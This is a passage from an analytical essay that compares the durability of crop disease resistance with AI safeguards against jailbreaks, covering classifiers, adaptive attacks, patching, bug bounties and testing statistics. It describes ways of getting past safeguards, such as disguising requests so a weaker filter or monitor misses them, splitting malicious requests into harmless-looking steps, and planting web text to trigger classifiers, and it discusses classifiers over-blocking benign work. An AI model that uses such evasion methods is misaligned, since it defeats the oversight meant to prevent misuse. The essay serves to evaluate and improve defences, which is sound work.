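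It is less certain that *Pc2* itself makes oats susceptible. Park and colleagues leave open whether one gene has both effects or two genes sit very close together on the chromosome. If there are two, a breeder might eventually find a rare plant with only the useful one, but crossing cannot separate the effects of a single gene. When *A chromosome-level, fully phased genome assembly of the oat crown rust fungus* appeared, researchers had not yet isolated any resistance gene from oats, and they still considered the link a puzzle.

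Illinois researchers had treated all their trial seed every year, which kept the blight from affecting yields on the state's test fields in 1946, the University of Illinois Agricultural Experiment Station (1947) explained. The treatment therefore hid the weakness of varieties that Illinois had been recommending to farmers. The station now advised against growing them from untreated seed. Of the resistant alternatives, Richland yielded so little that few farmers would want it, and Columbia was likely to suffer from rusts and smut.

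A hidden weakness does more damage when most farmers grow the same variety. A contributor to the Oat Newsletter (1950) warned that some oat varieties had become so widely grown that any defect in them was a major threat to the crop.

The barley gene *mlo* has held off mildew for four decades, but this kind of resistance may make plants more susceptible to other diseases. In *Evidence for Allele-Specific Levels of Enhanced Susceptibility of Wheat mlo Mutants*, Gruner, Esser and colleagues (2020) found that wheat with altered *Mlo* genes was more susceptible to the fungus that causes wheat blast. How much more depended on the alteration.

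### What is behind the classifier?

A strong AI safeguard can also hide weak ones, and researchers have measured this by switching off the outer layers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one classifier stopped nearly every attack, while the six other safeguards together let through more than half. Anyone who tested only the full set would have had little idea how weak those six were.

OpenAI found a similar result when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. With blocking switched off, the model solved almost as many cybersecurity tasks under a universal jailbreak as it usually does, so its own training provided almost no resistance to that jailbreak.

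There is much less evidence for the second part of the Vertifolia effect, in which the hidden layer of defence weakens. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while OpenAI was working mostly on its classifiers, the model's own refusals of high-risk biology attacks fell by about half, as we would expect from the effect, but its refusals of severe violence attacks rose. To show that strong classifiers cause the decline, a developer would need to make two similar models, choosing training methods for one by how well the whole system performs and for the other by how well the model performs alone.

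Such a decline is plausible, because training a model to refuse can also make it less useful. If the classifiers already block nearly every attack, a developer who looks only at the whole system will see the loss of usefulness from more refusal training and almost none of the benefit. But AI developers can avoid this more easily than breeders, because they can turn off a classifier whenever they like, whereas a breeder has to find a pathogen race that overcomes the major gene. When OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra more directly to refuse, it refused nearly all of those biology attacks, so any earlier decline was reversible.

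The model's own robustness matters most where classifiers don't restrict its output. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic says it gives some users this kind of unrestricted access. These users presumably pose less risk than the public, but an attacker who took over one of their accounts would face fewer layers of defence. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and can also cheaply remove its refusal training.

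A better model can also weaken the system around it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an attacker who communicates with a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. If a developer upgraded the main model but kept the old monitor, the upgrade could make this attack possible. AISI presents this as a possibility and gives no measured case. It also found that general ability provides little protection. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

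An AI version of Victoria blight would need an attacker who benefits when a safeguard responds. For example, someone could plant text on a web page that a classifier mistakes for a dangerous request, causing an AI agent that reads the page to abandon a harmless task. The attacker would gain no forbidden information but could disrupt other people's work, and a more sensitive classifier would make this easier. This attack is conjecture, and it differs importantly from the oat case because victorin killed the crop, while a wrongly triggered classifier can usually only interrupt a task or hand it to a weaker model.

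### The price of a safety margin

False positives are the closest thing in AI to the yield a crop may lose by carrying resistance. Both are a drawback for everyone who uses the defence, including those who would never have been attacked.

The growth penalty for resistance in crops is not fixed. Chan's *A trade-off between investment in molecular defense repertoires and growth in plants* summarises Giolai and Laine's comparison of many plant species. Wild plants with a higher density of major resistance genes in their DNA tended to grow less, but crop plants showed no such pattern. One possible reason is that breeders keep only the resistant plants that yield well. The comparison covers only major genes and reports only a correlation, so it doesn't rule out a penalty in any particular crop.

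Anthropic accepted a high cost when it launched Claude Fable 5. For cybersecurity, it trained the classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
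| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing security patches | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk requests, along with some benign ones. Blocking these requests catches harmful ones that the classifier would otherwise misjudge, and it makes jailbreaking harder. For example, a classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger and give a harmful request a 90. If the classifier blocks everything above 80, a jailbreak has to lower that score by 10 points. Blocking everything above 40 raises the required reduction to 50 points, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 80. Anthropic can adjust the size of the margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier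 models. It acknowledges that many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all requests blocked. Harmful and legitimate work can look very similar in this field. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting to release the model until it had a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

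*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August 2026. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

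Most of the benefit goes to people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and to healthcare professionals. Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for much of their work. Anthropic plans to give them access through programmes for trusted users.

The 85% figure measures the reduction in false positives, not the change in security. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, but it doesn't report attack success rates before and after the change. Part of the reduction came from distinguishing similar requests more accurately, which need not weaken the defence. But Anthropic's own diagram also shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin, so some jailbreaks may now be easier. Without attack success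 rates, an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater precision and how much from accepting more risk. The same question applies in reverse to the June cybersecurity fix, which increased false positives.

### Is it wrong to concentrate on the worst harms?

Developers don't spread their safeguards evenly. One model in *State of Jailbreaks* took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Xander Davies, the AISI researcher who gave the talk, calls attack time a rough measure, and the result covers one unnamed model. But AISI reports the same general pattern across its tests. It adds that protection can be uneven even within one category, with some models answering certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

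The measured gap doesn't demonstrate the Vertifolia effect. AISI explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one kind of misuse. Protection in the other categories could have stayed as weak as before. To show the Vertifolia effect, we would need evidence that strengthening the biology safeguards made the model worse at refusing other requests, and a single pair of attack times can't provide that.

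There are also good reasons to concentrate on biology. A successful attack there could kill many people, while many of the other requests that a model should refuse would lead to much smaller harms. AISI also points out that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without getting in the way of ordinary users. Applying strict classifiers to everything would be expensive. If a developer ran ten classifiers and each independently blocked 1% of harmless requests, together they would block

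1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

of them. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can also buy time. AISI expects weaker or unprotected models to gain the same dangerous abilities eventually, but a delay gives governments and others a chance to prepare.

The breeders who used *Pc2* could have made much the same argument. Crown rust was among the worst known diseases of oats, so it made sense to breed against it. But farmers then planted oats carrying the gene across much of the country before anyone knew what else it did. The equivalent risk for AI developers is that the most damaging use of a model turns out to be one they had considered minor and left almost undefended.

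A defence can concentrate on the worst harms without leaving everything else weak. The Recommended List gives extra weight to the most damaging diseases but still sets a minimum for many others, and Brown concludes from several cereal diseases that moderate resistance in most varieties controls disease effectively at a national scale. A developer could similarly set a minimum standard for each kind of harm, check it with the classifiers both on and off, and still spend most of its effort on biology. For the model Davies described, even a modest minimum of one hour would require a sixfold improvement outside biology.

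## How can one test whether a defence will last?

A developer who sets a minimum standard for each kind of harm can test whether a defence meets it using only attacks that already exist. Plant breeders have the same difficulty, because Johnson's definition of durable resistance requires years of wide use, and nobody can show that a new variety meets it before farmers grow it. Breeders still have to decide which varieties to release, so they have developed several tests to help.

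They also have to decide what counts as failure. Bourguet measures a resistance's durability by how long strains that overcome it take to make it ineffective, but adds that the choice of how common those strains must be before the resistance counts as broken is arbitrary. In the earlier example of a mutant whose odds double each generation, the mutant passes 1% of the population after about 13 generations and 50% after 20. With six generations a year, the resistance lasts 2.2 years if breakdown means 1% and 3.3 years if it means 50%.

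### How breeders test resistance

Pathologists keep panels of known races and infect seedlings of a new variety with each one. Within weeks, the breeder knows which races the variety resists. If the pattern matches that of a plant line with a known major gene, the variety probably carries the same gene and will probably fail where races that overcome it are common. But a panel can't include a race that hasn't yet evolved or been collected. The Ethiopian wheat Digalu would have passed a panel made up only of Ug99 and its relatives. Seedling tests also miss resistance that appears only in adult plants.

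Field trials at many sites over several years expose adult plants to different weather and different local pathogens. A variety that looks durable in one country may fail in another, as the yellow rust gene *Yr10* did. The main limit of trials, as Johnson explained, is their size. Suppose, for illustration, that a race able to overcome a new gene establishes itself about once for every 100,000 hectares grown for a year. Five hectares of trials over five years would have a 0.025% chance of revealing it. If farmers then planted 200,000 hectares, the chance that at least one such race would establish itself in the first year would be

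1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%.

Race surveys track the pathogen instead of the variety. Pathologists collect samples from farms each season and identify their races. If a race makes up a share *f* of the population, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 300 samples, the chance of missing a race is 74% if it makes up 0.1% of the population and 5% if it makes up 1%. In the doubling example, the race needs about seven generations to go from 1% to half the population, so growers would have a little over a year's warning. Surveys can't detect a race that does not exist yet. The race that overcame *Yr15* probably arose in late 2024, and British wheat ratings fell the next year.

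In laboratory evolution, researchers grow the pathogen on resistant plants for many generations, moving the survivors to fresh plants each time. Palloix and colleagues' virus experiments on peppers showed how useful this can be for comparing defences under the same conditions. It is much less useful for predicting how many years a resistance will last in the field, because a laboratory population is small and may lack a mutation that already exists there. A mutant that does well in the laboratory also might not survive winter or competition on a farm. Bourguet concludes that measuring durability requires long experiments across whole regions, which are notoriously difficult to run.

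These tests have rough counterparts for AI models:

| Crop test | Nearest AI test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of known races | Fixed set of known attacks | Attacks nobody has collected |
| Trials at many sites | Bug bounty or limited release | Rare attacks that need many attempts to find |
| Race survey | Monitoring of users and public jailbreaks | Attacks that nobody reports or notices |
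| Laboratory evolution | Adaptive test | Attacks beyond the testers' skill |

### Old attacks and later ones

A fixed attack set measures how well a model resists attacks that people have already found. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that, of the jailbreaks the security vendor 0DIN already knew about, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This suggests real progress, although 11 is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. These jailbreaks also predate Fable 5, so the count is weak evidence of how the model would fare against jailbreaks made for it.

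A time-split test comes closer to measuring durability. Researchers sort attacks by date, train a defence only on those from before a cut-off, and test it on those that appeared later. Piet and colleagues did this by training a detector on one month of jailbreaks and testing it over the next nine. Wheat breeders had an unplanned version of this test in 2011, when new races of yellow rust reached varieties they had selected for resistance to the old ones.

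Copies can make the result of a time-split test look too good. People repost old jailbreaks, so many "later" attacks may be earlier ones with a new date. Suppose that 80% of the later attacks are copies, and that the defence misses 1% of the copies and 40% of the truly new attacks. Its overall miss rate would be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%,

which hides how badly it does on new attacks. Researchers should report the two groups separately. They also need to check when the underlying model finished training, since a model trained on recent web pages may already have seen the later jailbreaks.

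Even without these problems, a time-split test uses later attacks that people aimed at other defences, as in Piet and colleagues' data.

### Letting attackers respond

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapt to each defence. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

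Three of the twelve defences trained models on known attacks, in the hope that the resistance would carry over to new ones. None of the twelve proved robust. Human attackers were especially effective. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, they succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack used for comparison succeeded in none.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore poor evidence that a defence will last. But the study doesn't show how long these defences would have lasted in use. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also tested each defence by itself, and a company's layered safeguards might last longer, especially if the company suspends accounts used for repeated attacks.

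Adaptive tests are better at exposing a weak defence than at proving that a defence is strong. One successful attacker shows a weakness, but an attacker may fail only because it is weak itself. For example, the attacker that Shah and colleagues trained missed kinds of jailbreak that already existed.

### Measuring a defence in hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It had found one in every system covered by its trends report, so a pass-or-fail test would not have separated strong safeguards from weak ones. For requests related to biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. AISI links this roughly 40-fold increase to extra layers of safeguards and companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

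In those two tests, the experts used an already public jailbreak on the earlier model but had to invent their own for the later one. A narrow patch that blocked only the public jailbreak might have raised the time needed to break the earlier model from minutes to hours. The later model probably resisted more than that one jailbreak, since experts would normally try the known ones before spending hours on a new one.

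A single time is also a noisy measurement. Suppose the time to a jailbreak is as unpredictable as the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, which statisticians model with an exponential distribution. If two defences are equally strong, the chance that one will last at least *k* times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + *k*).

For ten minutes and seven hours, *k* is 42 and the chance is about 5%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But a threefold difference would arise by luck half the time. *State of Jailbreaks* reports times of about 30 minutes and five hours for recent models from different companies. If each time comes from a single attempt, a tenfold difference like this would arise by luck about 18% of the time.

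Attackers' methods also improve, so they can do more in an hour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI developed a stronger attack method in February 2026. Two months later, AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. GPT-5.5 may still have had better safeguards than the model that took seven hours to jailbreak in the earlier test. AISI could check this by using its current methods on the older model, much as breeders grow the same control varieties in every trial.

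The result also depends on how much help the testers get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that direct access to classifier scores helped government testers refine their attacks. The definition of success matters too. CNAS reports that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agentic tasks, but Anthropic said at launch that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The time needed to break Fable 5 could therefore be hours, days or longer than the whole test, depending on the definition.

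Expert time measures only how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one that took seven hours to find, other people can copy it in minutes.

### Testing the patching process

Because jailbreaks are easy to copy, protection also depends on how quickly the developer fixes them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could test this. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a set level.

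Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Paid testers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained over time. The resulting curve shows how long the first success took and whether later answers were just as hard to get.

The developer uses these curves to estimate how much the safeguards would delay a real attacker. If an attacker can use *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model, then *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, the total is

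*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*).

For example, an attacker who needs 30 answers and can get three a day would take 10 days without safeguards. If repeated searches for new jailbreaks add 40 days, the total rises to 50. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak after two days and nobody patches it, the total is only 12.

In the safety case, the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An ordinary test would understate the benefit of this patching, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests in one day, whereas a real attacker could act on only a few answers before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after a tester obtains three answers, whichever comes first.

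If the safeguards are strong, testers may find too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate test for this situation:

1. A tester finds a jailbreak.
2. The developer edits it to make *N* variants.
3. The developer gives one variant to each of *N* testers.
4. The developer treats each variant as a separate case of what might have happened, and averages the results.

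The variants provide less information than their number suggests, because they all come from the same jailbreak. If two jailbreaks yield 20 variants each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 cases are worth only

40 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 3.8

independent ones. This procedure also tests the patching process as a whole and not the breadth of a single patch. To measure breadth, a developer would need to train on the original jailbreak alone, keep the variants out of training, and then test them against the patched system.

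Clymer and colleagues don't let the developer train on the testers' queries except through the normal patching process. Otherwise the safeguards might get better at stopping only these particular testers. Breeders would run the same risk if they selected only for resistance to the races in their panel.

Testing continues after release, when testers can also search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is going to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month would have been fast enough. But Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. They also assume an attacker needs weeks of work with the model, so their argument is hard to apply to harms that someone could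 cause with only a few answers.

### What does it prove if testers find nothing?

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks for specific tasks, but no universal one.

That result puts a limit on how often such testers would find a universal jailbreak. Suppose they find them at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which testers would find nothing 5% of the time:

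e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*.

With 1,000 hours of work, the rate could be as high as 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, but it could also be much lower. The same kind of calculation for the two task-specific jailbreaks gives an upper limit of about 6.3 per 1,000 hours.

These limits apply only to attackers with the same skills, tools and access as the testers. CNAS describes a larger test of Anthropic's defences, reported in January 2026, in which testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. That lowers the limit to about 1.8 per 1,000 hours. But AISI developed its stronger attack method the following month, and no calculation based on the earlier testers' results could have accounted for it.

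The calculation also counts all hours equally. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of continuous work to find, 500 people who each try for two hours will never find it, even though they spend 1,000 hours in total. Ten people who each work for 100 hours might find several. Anthropic says that sustained work with government testers has uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do.

After release, users can supply 1,000 hours very quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For illustration, suppose it has 200 million users and that a few of them spend an hour a week trying to jailbreak it:

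| Share of users who try | Hours of attempts per week | Time to reach 1,000 hours | Universal jailbreaks per week at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 5 weeks | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 days | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 8.4 hours | 60 |

The last column shows the highest numbers consistent with the bug bounty result. The real numbers are probably far lower, because most users are less skilled than people who enter bug bounties, and many would try the same well-known tricks. On June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had had access to the model for only three days.

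Doing enough testing before release to rule out such discoveries would be impractical. If users spent 2,000 hours a week on attempts, they would spend 104,000 hours a year. To show with 95% confidence that they would find fewer than one universal jailbreak a year on average, testers would have to work for 312,000 hours without finding any. That would take one person, working 1,920 hours a year, more than 160 years.

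Developers therefore also need to watch for jailbreaks after release, as plant pathologists survey for new races of a pathogen. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study and respond to jailbreaks. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for a later version, Fable 5.1. That result is more reassuring if skilled people spent many hours looking.

### A test plan for a patch

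Since each kind of test misses something, a developer needs several to judge whether a patch will last. After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer could follow these steps:

1. Save a copy of the old safeguards and write variants of the jailbreak. Keep most of the variants out of training, then patch.
2. Test the same attack again. To support a claim that the patch blocks over 99% of attempts, the developer needs about 300 attempts without a success.
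3. Test the variants that were not part of the training. Report light rewording separately from larger changes.
4. Let skilled attackers adapt to the patched system for a fixed number of hours. Have equally skilled attackers work on the old system for comparison.
5. Repeat these tests after every update to the model or its safeguards. Add new jailbreaks to the set and keep the old ones.
6. Record false positives every time, using harmless requests from the kind of work that the patch is most likely to disrupt.

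If lightly reworded versions of the jailbreak get through, the patch is narrow. If those variants fail but adaptive attackers break the new system as quickly as the old one, the patch has blocked one kind of attack and left others just as easy. CNAS recommends that US government agencies also reproduce newly reported jailbreaks and their variants, and test them on models from across the industry.

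Results from different dates are comparable only if the developer judges success the same way each time. Researchers often use automated judges to decide whether a jailbreak worked, and these judges disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on answers that people had labelled. One set contained 330 answers in which the model had not refused, 73 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge, JADES, counted about 4% of the failed attempts as successes. For the JailbreakBench judge, Mu's figures imply about 12%. If a developer switched from JADES to the JailbreakBench judge between two tests, the measured success rate of attacks could rise from 4% to 12% even if the patch still stopped every attack.

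The developer should also record how much each successful jailbreak helps an attacker, because this can change even when the model doesn't. On Anthropic's proposed severity scale of 0 to 4, a jailbreak that reveals a software flaw nobody else can find may score high, but the same jailbreak scores 0 once every security scanner detects the flaw.

A comparison of the old and patched classifiers should also account for false positives. Suppose a patch cuts the success rate of the variants from 20% to 10% but raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. The old classifier might have done equally well if the developer had made it stricter. To find out, the developer can adjust the old classifier until it also blocks 2% of harmless requests, then test the variants against it. If only 10% get through, training on the reported jailbreak has protected against its variants no better than a stricter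 setting would have.

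## Where does the comparison with crops fail?

Pathogens mutate at random, but people who write jailbreaks can plan, so a patch is more likely to fail than a resistance gene of similar breadth. However, AI developers can watch attacks as they happen and repair a defence far faster than breeders can. Judging by the crop record would therefore lead us to underestimate both how likely a patch is to fail and how quickly it can be repaired.

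### Planning and copying

A mutation usually spreads only if it helps the pathogen by itself. If a fungus needs two mutations to infect a pyramid and neither helps alone, a single spore has to happen to have both. A person who suspects that a model has two safeguards can change two parts of an attack at once. Developers who stack safeguards therefore lose much of the protection that a pyramid gets from the rarity of double mutants.

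People can also plan attacks that take several steps. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, describes research led by the Alan Turing Institute on AI programming tools such as GitHub Copilot. The system refused the vast majority of malicious requests when researchers made them directly, but complied with all of them when they spread each one over a series of harmless-looking steps. A pathogen would be unlikely to evolve such an attack, because it would gain nothing from the early steps until the last one succeeded.

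On the other hand, people who plan can be deterred. Rust spores keep landing on resistant wheat even if they rarely infect it, whereas a criminal who expects a jailbreak to take weeks may give up or try another company's model. Developers can also plan ahead by paying people to invent the next jailbreak, while breeders mostly have to wait for the next race of rust to appear.

Jailbreaks also spread much faster than pathogens. Ug99 and its relatives took years to reach 13 countries. A jailbreak is text, so one post can spread it worldwide in a day, and it may work on several companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two techniques that worked on a number of AI services. A new pathogen race stays rare for many generations before it damages a crop, but a jailbreak can become common before anyone has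 surveyed for it.

When people post a jailbreak publicly and others copy it, that also helps the developer. Its staff can read the post, and thousands of nearly identical prompts are easy to spot in the logs. An attacker who wants a jailbreak to keep working has to keep it secret, which limits how many people can use it.

### What does a jailbreak cost the attacker?

Resistance tends to last when a pathogen loses fitness by overcoming it. A jailbreak may have a similar drawback, because an elaborate disguise can distract the model and make its answer worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured accuracy drops of up to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the drops were no smaller for more capable models.

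Newer results suggest that attackers can avoid most of this loss in accuracy. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they used, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested different models from the 2025 study and counted the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

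The loss was larger on tests that needed reasoning than on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The loss may therefore give more protection against long cyberattacks than against requests for facts. But the universal jailbreak that OpenAI tested on GPT-5.6 Sol barely lowered the model's score on long cybersecurity tasks, so this protection isn't dependable.

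The jailbreaks that get past classifiers matter most. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some elaborate encodings got past them in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI developed in February 2026, got past the classifiers in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced ability by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not make the answers worse. A stricter classifier may therefore take longer to beat without reducing the quality of the answers the attacker gets.

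A mutant fungus competes with other strains, so a small handicap can eliminate it. Even a large loss of answer quality would rarely make a jailbreak pointless, though, because the model would otherwise refuse to answer. The time and skill needed to find the jailbreak are probably a greater obstacle, and only the person who finds it faces that.

An unused jailbreak also doesn't die out the way a virulent race can. If virulence slows a race's reproduction on every plant, that race can become rare once farmers stop growing the variety it overcame, and breeders may be able to use the old gene again. A jailbreak saved in a file has no such disadvantage, so a developer who drops an old patch should expect the old attack to return, however long nobody has used it.

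### Can fast repair replace durability?

Developers can log prompts, suspend accounts and retrain a classifier within days. A breeder needs years to produce a new variety, and a farmer can't change seed that is already in the ground. The earlier formula for patches gives the share of time exposed as the repair time divided by the sum of the repair time and the time to the next break. Some illustrative cases show how much the difference in speed is worth:

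| Defence | Time to repair | Time to the next break | Share of time exposed | Breaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard with fast patching | 3 days | 30 days | 9% | 11 |
| More durable safeguard, slower patching | 30 days | 300 days | 9% | 1.1 |
| Crop variety | 8 years | 5 years | 62% | 0.08 |

The share depends only on the ratio between the two times. The safeguard with fast patching lasts ten times as long as its repair takes. A breeder who needs eight years would need varieties that last 80 years to match it. Fast patching can therefore make up for quite fragile safeguards, but only up to a point. If attackers needed only six hours to find each jailbreak, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, a developer would have to discover, fix and test each one in 36 minutes to keep exposure at 9%.

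The 62% is unfair to breeders, because it applies only if they wait for the old variety to fail before starting on a new one. If they started when they released the old one, there would be a gap of three years in every eight, or 38%. Two breeding programmes that each released a variety every eight years, four years apart, would leave no gap, as long as the fungus had not already adapted to the new genes. Developers get a similar benefit when red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, find a jailbreak before criminals do.

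Repair time also includes the time before the developer notices the problem, which can be much longer than the repair itself. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests stayed off for eleven months on platforms that its human contractors used. This was a gap in coverage and not a jailbreak, but it shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose that a developer fixes 90% of jailbreaks in three days but takes eleven months, or about 330 days, to notice and fix the other 10%. The average repair time is then

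0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 330 = 35.7 days,

and with 30 days between breaks, the share of time exposed rises from 9% to 54%.

Some jailbreaks also take a long time to fix after the developer knows about them. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak with no near-term fix, such as one that exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

Finally, the share of time exposed is a poor measure of risk when a single break can cause great harm, because a fast repair can't prevent harm that happens before the repair starts. Suppose each break has a 2% chance of immediately leading to catastrophic misuse. The safeguard that breaks 11 times a year would have about a 20% chance of catastrophe each year, and the one that breaks 1.1 times a year about 2%, although both are exposed 9% of the time.

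Peng and colleagues, who proposed rapid response as an alternative to perfect robustness, accept this limit. They expect rapid response to work better when an attacker needs many exchanges, or when people usually jailbreak a model for minor things before anyone tries something dangerous. They also warn that attackers who know how the repairs work might design attacks to exploit them. Fast patching can therefore largely make up for a defence that doesn't last when misuse is slow and visible, but it helps very little when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

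### Is patching the wrong approach?

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers are repeating an old mistake from computer security by patching specific attacks and leaving many similar ones open. New attacks are also easier to make than new defences, so a defender who only reacts will keep falling behind. They report that for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024, one simple phrase could override the instructions that developers gave OpenAI's models.

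Williams-King and colleagues mainly draw a comparison with memory errors, which are program faults that let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory. Programmers spent decades adding protections to languages such as C, and attackers kept getting around them. These errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them by design. The researchers see a similar underlying fault in language models, which receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one input, with no strict boundary between them.

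Strong guarantees are possible in software, but they are expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year. It has about four errors, whereas ordinary professional code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. But harmful requests, unlike memory errors, have no exact definition, and in cybersecurity the same request may come from an attacker or a defender. Willison (2026) quotes a commenter on the Amazon case who argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

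The case against patching is stronger where the weakness comes from the design. Quanta Magazine describes researchers who disguised requests so that the main model could understand them but the filter could not. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok passed these requests on, and the models answered. AISI had raised the possibility of a similar attack on weak monitors. A developer can patch one disguise, but the weakness will remain as long as the filter is much less capable than the model. A filter as capable as the model would cost far more to run.

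Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, also objects to training on discovered attacks. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, she compares it to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do, which can never be exhaustive. The training data can't include every attack, but a model can learn to refuse attacks that aren't in it. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused most attacks from an attacker it had not trained against.

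Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, propose to make defence a continuous process, modelled on the immune system. Their position paper appears in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They call the idea "safe-by-coevolution", and it works as follows:

1. The developer verifies that the current system stays within a defined safety margin.
2. Simulated attackers look for weaknesses, and the system trains on what they find. Each upgrade has to stay within the margin.
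3. The developer repeats this as the system becomes more capable.
4. If the system crosses a critical limit, the developer stops it, redefines the margin and rebuilds from a version that can pass verification.

The immune system is in one way a better model for AI than a crop, because AI safeguards, unlike plants, can learn from an attack. OpenAI's self-play training with GPT-Red already resembles the simulated attacks, and it made models more robust. But a species can survive many deaths while its immunity improves, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic errors of that kind are unacceptable for advanced AI.

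The plan therefore depends on verifying every upgrade correctly. If each check were 99% reliable, the chance that 50 upgrades were all as safe as they appeared would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. Verification would also have to cover attacks nobody has seen, so continual training doesn't remove the need for a durable defence.

### What does the NIST argument prove?

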